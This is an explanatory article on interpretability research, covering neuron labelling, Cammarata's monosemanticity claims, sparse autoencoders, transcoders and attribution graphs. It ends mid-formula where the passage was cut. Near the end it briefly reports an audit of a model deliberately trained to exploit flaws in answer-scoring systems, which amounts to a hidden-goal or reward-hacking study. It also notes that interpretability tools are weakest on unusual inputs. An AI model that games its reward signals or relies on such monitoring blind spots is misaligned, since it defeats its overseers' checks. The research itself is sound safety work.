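In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The model has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to go through, so the researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, do the labeling.

For each neuron, researchers collected passages that strongly activated it and recorded its activation on every token. GPT-4 received these passages with the activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of further passages, without seeing the real activations. A program scored the description, essentially by correlating the predictions with the real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

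An invented example shows what the score rewards:

| | the | ferry | left | harbour | late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "ships" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Predicted from "ships and ports" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.99 |

OpenAI counted descriptions that scored above 0.7, meaning that the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activation. The project could interpret only about 5,200 neurons by this test, or 1.7 per cent according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

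In 2023, this procedure could explain 1.7 per cent of neurons, but the share that have a meaning a person could grasp may be much larger. A neuron can get a low score even if it responds to a clear pattern, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, described it badly, or described it well and then failed to apply the description token by token. The result is therefore weaker evidence that neurons are hopelessly mixed than it seemed at the time.

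### Do the labels hold up?

A neuron's label may fit the examples that suggested it and fail on others. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested this on 64 neurons near the output of an image network. Software proposed a label for each neuron, and the researchers collected pictures of the named thing from Google Images. They confirmed a label if the neuron was active on at least 80 per cent of those pictures. Of the 64 labels, 32 passed, including "crosswalk", "pillow" and "bidet". For 29 of those 32, the neuron also responded more strongly to pictures that matched the label than to other pictures, and the difference was statistically significant.

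A neuron can pass this test and still be a poor guide to what a picture shows. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95 per cent of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also on 52.57 per cent of the other pictures. If one picture in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, then out of 10,000 pictures the neuron will be active on 95 that do and about 5,200 that don't. Someone who concludes from the neuron's being active that a picture shows a snowy mountain will be wrong about 98 times in 100. The strength of the activation may help, but the label alone doesn't specify how strong it has to be.

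Perhaps one label per neuron is simply too few. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For one randomly selected neuron in an image network, the description begins

$$2.26\,(\text{birdhouse})+1.17\,(\text{slot machine})+1.12\,(\text{wind instrument})+0.90\,(\text{rodent})$$

Whether this neuron has four meanings or one depends on whether the person describing it thinks of objects or of shapes. The objects seem unrelated, but an older labelling method had given the neuron the label "animals and things with black dots", which would cover the hole in a birdhouse, the finger holes of a wind instrument and the eyes of a mouse.

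What a neuron appears to respond to also depends on which texts someone chose to test it with, because its activation varies with everything around the thing of interest (Wilam 2026, *Calibrated concept profiles*). For a model that writes computer code, Wilam addresses this by generating the texts from a stated list of components. To find the neurons that respond to a `for` loop, he takes each neuron's average activation on programs that contain one and subtracts its average on programs that use the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. He then divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary spread on code of all kinds. A neuron that averages 3.0 on loops and 2.6 on the bare word, with an ordinary spread of 0.2, scores 2.

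Wilam also samples the whole set of programs twice to see how much the numbers vary by chance, and does not interpret a Python construct if scrambled data give a similar result. Of the 188 constructs he tested, 19 failed this check. Even with these precautions, the choice of what counts as ordinary changes which neurons the method picks out. Claims about millions of neurons in a large language model have so far rested on looser tests.

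### The V-shape and the overgrown neuron

*The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that Nick Cammarata's earlier work left him pessimistic about the field. In October 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability start-up Goodfire, he argues that he and his colleagues had misread the main evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

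He looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and asked what single thing they might have in common. His answer, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, is that the neuron detects a V-shape. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen from the right angle.

The new label fits pictures that nobody had used to arrive at the old one. If it covered only cats and cars, it would not be very useful, because it is easy to find something that any two pictures have in common. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Nobody could have predicted these responses from the label "cats and cars", which is good evidence that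 the old description of this neuron was wrong. Cammarata reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a shape or pose shared by different kinds of object.

A second piece of evidence for superposition came from the same network. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found that a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that would show a feature being stored and recovered this way.

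Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He modernised the architecture but kept the same size and training data, and he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If superposition were a response to lack of room, shrinking the network should make its neurons more mixed. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as all cars, while neurons in the large ones covered particular kinds of car.

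*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment at Anthropic that partly supports the idea that architecture matters. A different activation function raised from 35 to 60 per cent the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. But the change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find, so the network as a whole may not be easier to understand.

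Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as a replacement for superposition. A neuron first detects one thing and, as training goes on, comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the pairing of a spelling fragment with a phrase about home repairs arbitrary. Recursive generalization groups things because they are similar in some way, whereas superposition groups them because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, a researcher can work out what the similarity is.

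Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things actually respond to one. Cammarata describes a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He thinks that researchers often call a neuron polysemantic when they haven't yet found a good explanation for it, perhaps because their tools are poor or the network is badly trained. He accepts superposition as a possible cause but thinks it is rare enough for researchers to ignore.

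### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Cammarata's evidence for language models consists mostly of percentages. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A *pole* is one of the two directions in which a neuron can be active. Neurons in GPT-2 have in effect only one, because they turn negative sums into values close to zero. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, as in most recent models, multiply two weighted sums, after putting one of them through a nonlinear function $f$:

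$$a=f(w\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$$

The output of one of these neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the texts that produce these two extremes, or poles, need not be similar. A neuron that goes strongly positive for sailing and strongly negative for tax law has two meanings, but each pole is clean because it corresponds to a single subject. If 90 per cent of all poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those would still respond to two unrelated subjects.

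It is tempting to set the 90 per cent beside the 1.7 per cent from 2023 and conclude that the field has advanced fifty-fold. As Mowshowitz points out, the comparison is not like for like. The figures come from different models and count different things:

| Source | What was counted | What a unit had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Have a description that predicts its activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
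| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 randomly sampled neurons of GPT-2 XL | Have just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Have one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The middle row, which comes from Hindustan Times, is the closest to a fair comparison, because it concerns the same model as the 2023 figure. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70 per cent is only about 4 points either way. The tests still differ greatly. A description can capture a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activations badly. "The Titanic", for example, does not indicate how active a neuron will be on "iceberg" compared with "deck". Looser tests were already giving higher figures before GPT-4 labelled anything. In the Anthropic experiment, people found a quick hypothesis for 35 per cent of neurons even without the new activation function. A strict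 rubric can lower the figure. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the one-layer model Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 points out of 14.

The interpretation of a neuron also depends on how the researcher treats its weak activations. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 10,000, always in text about the Titanic, and activates at about 0.5 on one token in ten. The strong activations have one meaning, but averaged over all text they come to 0.001 per token, while the weak ones come to 0.05, fifty times as much. Anyone trying to explain an answer about tax or chest pain will almost always see only the weak activations.

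Cammarata writes that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and that readers should treat the figure as a rough guide. When he looked at real cases more closely, the weak activations were mostly on related topics. The Titanic neuron in his essay, for example, activates weakly on other voyages and on the steam engines of the period. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text. In the small sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

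### What other researchers made of it

The strongest praise came from OpenAI, where an employee who posts as roon wrote that the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Specialists in interpretability were less enthusiastic.

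Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron may illustrate his objection, since most people would say that a fragment of spelling and "do it yourself" are two meanings. Cammarata answers that we should treat such a neuron as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the meanings are similar within the network.

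The disagreement is partly about how to count, but whether a neuron's meanings belong together is also a factual question. If they do, someone who knows a few of them should be able to predict others on new text, as "V-shape" predicted pool tables. Under superposition, those predictions should fail. Anyone could run this test on a random sample of neurons from a language model, with the predictions written down in advance, and the result would be more useful than another percentage. The essay's examples are suggestive, but Cammarata chose them, and he came up with each connection after seeing what the neuron responded to.

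According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. This is too harsh on the half about image models, where Cammarata retrained networks and compared them. It is fairer to the part about language models, where Cammarata describes his audits as preliminary and leaves the details to a companion paper.

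Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable trigger, while Hilton estimates how much of the computation anyone can explain. A person could know the trigger of every neuron in a model without knowing how the model does long division.

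Cammarata has conceded part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay labels as highly speculative its boldest claim, that reading neurons and circuits directly might be most of what interpretability needs. He maintains, however, that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, because each explained neuron narrows down the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it.

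### If every label were correct

Suppose Cammarata is right about everything, and someone publishes an accurate label for both poles of every neuron in Qwen3-32B. The model has 64 blocks with 25,600 neurons each, so there would be about 3.3 million labels. A physician who wanted to know why the model recommended fast-tracking a patient could look up the labels for every neuron that was active at the time.

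The catalogue would leave out the attention steps, which contain no neurons of this kind. These steps control which earlier words affect the current one, so the catalogue might show that a neuron labelled "raised troponin" was active, but not whether the troponin was this patient's or another's mentioned in the same notes.

A label for what activates a neuron is also not a description of what the neuron does to the output. The *Neuron Persona Library* approaches neurons from the output side. Its makers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Nobody could read that effect off a list of the texts that normally activate those neurons. (Pushing a neuron by hand may put the model in a state that it never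 reaches by itself, so the replies do not show what the neurons do in ordinary use either.)

What a neuron contributes can also depend on which other neurons are active. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, in Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The problem is real even in the two-neuron networks that fast-track a patient, one when either neuron is active and the other only when both are. Perfect labels, "abnormal ECG" for neuron A and "raised troponin" for neuron B, would not tell a physician which network she was dealing with. To find out whether the patient would still have been fast-tracked with a normal troponin, someone has to examine how A and B connect to the output, or switch B off and see whether the decision changes.

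## Explaining with learned features and attribution graphs

To find out how an abnormal ECG and a raised troponin combine in a model's recommendation, a researcher needs internal units that each stand for one thing, and a way to see how those units affect one another. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic thought individual neurons mixed too many concepts to serve as these units, a view that Cammarata now disputes. The researchers trained a second network to find better units, called *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept each. In 2025, the same group connected features in *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

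### Training a second network to find features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that takes in a language model's activations and tries to rebuild them from a short list of ingredients. Its input is a vector $x$, which holds the activations at one place in the model while the model processes one token. The first half, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

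The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by the feature's activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training sets the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$. There are usually far more features than numbers in $x$, so many different combinations could rebuild the same activations, and training needs a rule for choosing among them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a loss with two terms, which training makes as small as it can. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

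$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second penalizes the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4. Feature A points along the first neuron, feature B along the second, and feature C in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of 5 on C reconstructs the layer exactly, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Activations of 3 on A and 4 on B also reconstruct it exactly, but with a penalty of $7\lambda$, so the loss is lower with C alone. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lower still when C's activation is 4.5, because this reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 of squared error. The penalty that keeps the number of active features small therefore also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate.

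The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards, much as they label neurons. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their small model was active on DNA sequences and raised the probability of tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". No neuron did the same, and DNA made up only a very small fraction of the texts that activated the neuron with the most similar activity.

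### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The model in that 2023 study had a single block with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. An annotator scoring interpretability out of 14 gave the median neuron 0 and the median feature 12, judging each feature one slice of its activation range at a time. To measure how much the features missed, the researchers replaced the model's activations with ones rebuilt from the 4,096 features. This harmed the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer would have. With 131,072 features, it did 5.5 per cent as much harm.

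In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The features represented concepts ranging from famous people to errors in computer code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures.

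Some features also controlled what the model wrote. When the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Forcing up a feature for code errors on correct code made the model invent an error message, and forcing it far down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have had without the fault. These experiments are better evidence for a feature's label than a list of texts that activate it, because they connect the label to the feature's effect on the output.

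The dictionary of features was far from complete. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent with no explanation in terms of features. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts were the likeliest to be missing, and Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary of about a billion live features. (A model can still represent a rare concept by combining common ones, as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.)

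### A stand-in model that researchers can trace

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, so it describes the model's state at one point but not how the model got from that state to the next one. A *transcoder* instead learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, which means its features can replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

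$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. Training again combines a reconstruction error, added up over all layers, with a charge for active features.

The researchers then replace the neurons in all the language model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features. The result, which they call the *replacement model*, keeps the original's attention steps. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which left out the easy ones.

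The stand-in disagrees with the original model half the time, which would make it unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at every layer and token, and add that difference to the transcoder's output. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They influence other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from.

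With the corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This exact match is no evidence that the two work in the same way, since any set of accounts balances once someone adds a line for the discrepancy. It matters more how large the corrections are:

| What researchers decomposed | Features | What the features missed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 512 neurons (2023) | 4,096 | 21% of the layer's benefit to prediction |
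| The same layer | 131,072 | 5.5% of that benefit |
| Middle of Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million, about 12 million of them live | Up to 35% of the variance |
| Feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model (2025) | 10 million | Reconstruction error of 11.5% |
| Feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | 30 million | Reconstruction error of 21.7% |

The rows use three different measures, so comparisons are valid only between the first two rows and between the last two. In the last two, the larger and more capable model has the larger error despite having three times as many features.

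### Drawing the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at the values they had in the original run. The connections between features are then linear, and the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input.

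One nonlinear step remains, at the features themselves. A transcoder feature passes on its input if the input reaches a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. To use invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3.5 and receives 3.0 from "Texas", 2.0 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 6.0. Removing "say a capital" lowers the feature to 4.0, a drop equal to the 2.0 on the arrow. Removing "Texas" leaves an input of 3.0, which is below the threshold, so the feature drops from 6.0 to zero, twice the 3.0 on its arrow. As with scores for neurons, someone who wants to know what would have happened otherwise still has to intervene.

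A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The program estimates how much each node influences the output, directly or indirectly, and discards the least influential. Each pruned graph has a completeness score, which roughly measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a harsher setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Researchers then group nodes that play the same part on the prompt and draw each group as one box. They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

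### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have been trained on so many sentences containing both cities that "Dallas" and "capital" lead straight to "Austin". The output is the same in both cases, so it can't show which process the model used. Changing the prompt doesn't show this either. With Oakland in place of Dallas, the model should answer "Sacramento", but it could have memorised that pair too.

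In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of "Austin". Arrows also run directly from Dallas to Austin. According to the graph, the model uses the two-step route through Texas and the direct route from Dallas at the same time.

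The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also held for the original model. They pushed each group of features below zero and observed how the other groups changed. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", had little effect on "say a capital", and made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

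In the most informative test, the researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, its answer would not have depended on the state features, so the result is good evidence that the intermediate step is real and affects the answer.

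This is a better explanation than any list of neuron scores because it identifies the intermediate step and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes that step. It is also heavily simplified. For instance, one of the features in the "Texas" box responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

The interventions have limits too. Pushing features below zero is a stronger intervention than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their technique holds the earlier layers at the values the graph predicts. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, which do not have this problem.

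### How often it works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The figure is their own impression, which they say is hard to quantify. They add that even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Anthropic estimated in its summary of the research that understanding the circuits in a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at three hours per graph, a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Most tokens are not worth graphing, but someone has to decide which ones are, and recent models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

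Most of the failures have known causes. The biggest is that the method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. The graph traced that answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A physician who gave a model a list of possible diagnoses could likewise get an explanation that doesn't show why the model chose one of them.

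Error nodes can also dominate a graph. In one test, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are least accurate on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety investigators care about.

A third gap is that attribution graphs leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and they are active by default. When the model recognises a famous name, other features suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why these "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but that method works only for someone who already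 suspects what is missing.

### Random networks score well too

Researchers who train an autoencoder usually report how well a language model can match its features to their written descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured those scores for networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the parameters of the Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomized models, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested whether a language model could use a description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

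In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test did not produce high scores for everything.

This is probably because text itself has structure. If a random network turns every occurrence of "troponin" into the same random vector, an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the feature's label will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the randomised networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as expected if the model was building more abstract concepts.

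Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They got many single-token features and others they could not interpret, and concluded that training had added real structure. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found a clear gap in small models, which narrowed as the models grew.

The criticism therefore shows that a high average score for labels does not establish that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. It applies much less to the Dallas experiment, because a randomised network has no correct answer to change. Heap and colleagues ask researchers to routinely report a randomised baseline, which would take little compute compared with training the autoencoder on the real model.

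A related test left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only 3 to 8 per cent worse at detecting a property of a text from five features. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points rebuilt activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did, and sometimes better. If almost random directions do about as well on these measures, a good score is weak evidence that the model uses the trained directions.

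### Simpler methods often do better

If features really are the concepts a model works with, they ought to be useful for controlling it. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this. It gives a model ordinary instructions while a method tries to work a chosen concept, such as baseball, into the answers. A second language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

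$$\frac{3}{1/s_1+1/s_2+1/s_3}$$

which is 2 for a perfect answer, 1.5 if one score drops to 1, and 0 if any score is 0. A method that forces baseball into every sentence and ruins the answer gets nothing. The subtitle of *AxBench* gives the result: "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The most effective method was to ask the model in the prompt to mention the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. The original test used feature labels written by language models, taken from an online catalogue, and applied one steering strength to all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each feature. With these changes, steering with features in Google's Gemma 2 model worked almost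 as well as LoRA, a standard way of training a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting.

As Jørgensen and Hansen say, the comparison with prompting is a little unfair to features, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But their own comparison favours features, because they discarded those with little effect on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result suggests that some of the poor performance came from bad labels rather than bad features. This is only partly encouraging for using features as explanations, because such explanations consist largely of the labels.

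Researchers can mislabel features even when the labels are easy to check. In their work on two-digit sums, Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly which problems activated each feature. When they judged from sample texts alone, they repeatedly got the labels wrong. For example, they thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect much more trouble with features for refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

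### Which features, and whose mechanism?

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and what the features stand for depends on that number. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest, a pattern called *feature splitting*. Splitting can reveal a distinction nobody had thought to look for. In the 2023 model, a single feature for Base64 split into three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the exact number of features matters less than it seems, since a small dictionary summarizes what a larger one shows in detail.

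Splitting can make a model's decision harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A general feature can also be inactive where a more specific one is active instead, so a feature for American cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles. If a general "heart attack" feature was inactive, a researcher could not infer that the possibility played no part in the model's output, because a more specific feature might have been active. Researchers can work around this on a single prompt by grouping features by hand, but the explanation then depends partly on their judgement.

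More seriously, an attribution graph explains the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Two networks can produce the same activations on familiar text by different means, then produce different ones on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the corrected replacement and to the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the influence between two features in the graph predicted fairly well how much removing one would affect the other in the original, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

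Some of the mismatch comes from the same design choice that makes the graphs readable. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers, so paths through the graph are short, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for transcoders that handle one layer each. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this into features in the first layer. If the original model does contain this reinforcement, the shorter graph leaves it out.

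Analyzing the original model's neurons directly would avoid the need for a stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons with their weak activations set to zero did worse than transcoder features on every measure in their tests, but they say that graphs of neurons can still be useful. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in recent models have one main function, the comparison is worth repeating on those models. Other researchers have looked for better units by splitting the model's weights into simpler pieces.

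### What the tools are used for

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

By 2026, researchers were also judging this work by whether it makes models safer. Barez and colleagues discuss three main uses: erasing or editing what a model knows, steering what it writes, and monitoring it for signs of trouble. They distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, from a "pragmatic" kind that seeks results on safety tasks. A monitor can be useful without explaining any of the model's answers.

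Lindsey and colleagues tried auditing a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for hidden goals. The model had been trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. One such flaw was a preference for poems followed by a second poem about writing the first. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject, and suppressing them cut the probability of the extra poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. They warn that there is "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss an unknown problem, so finding no problem should reassure people only slightly.

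Laboratories report such results in ways that make them hard for outsiders to judge. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots, partly for commercial reasons. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but also as a biased sample of what the model does. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are private, but anyone can use the released software to try a similar experiment on an open-weight model.

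## Explaining with small groups of neurons and weights

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so researchers have to check its arrows against the original. They can avoid this check by building explanations from the model's own parts, either its existing neurons or simpler pieces of its weight matrices, which researchers first have to find. A small enough group of either kind fits on a page, and researchers can test it by switching it off. But several different groups can pass these tests.

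### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Their main test uses sentences such as "The parents", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they hold every unit outside it at its average activation and calculate

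$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

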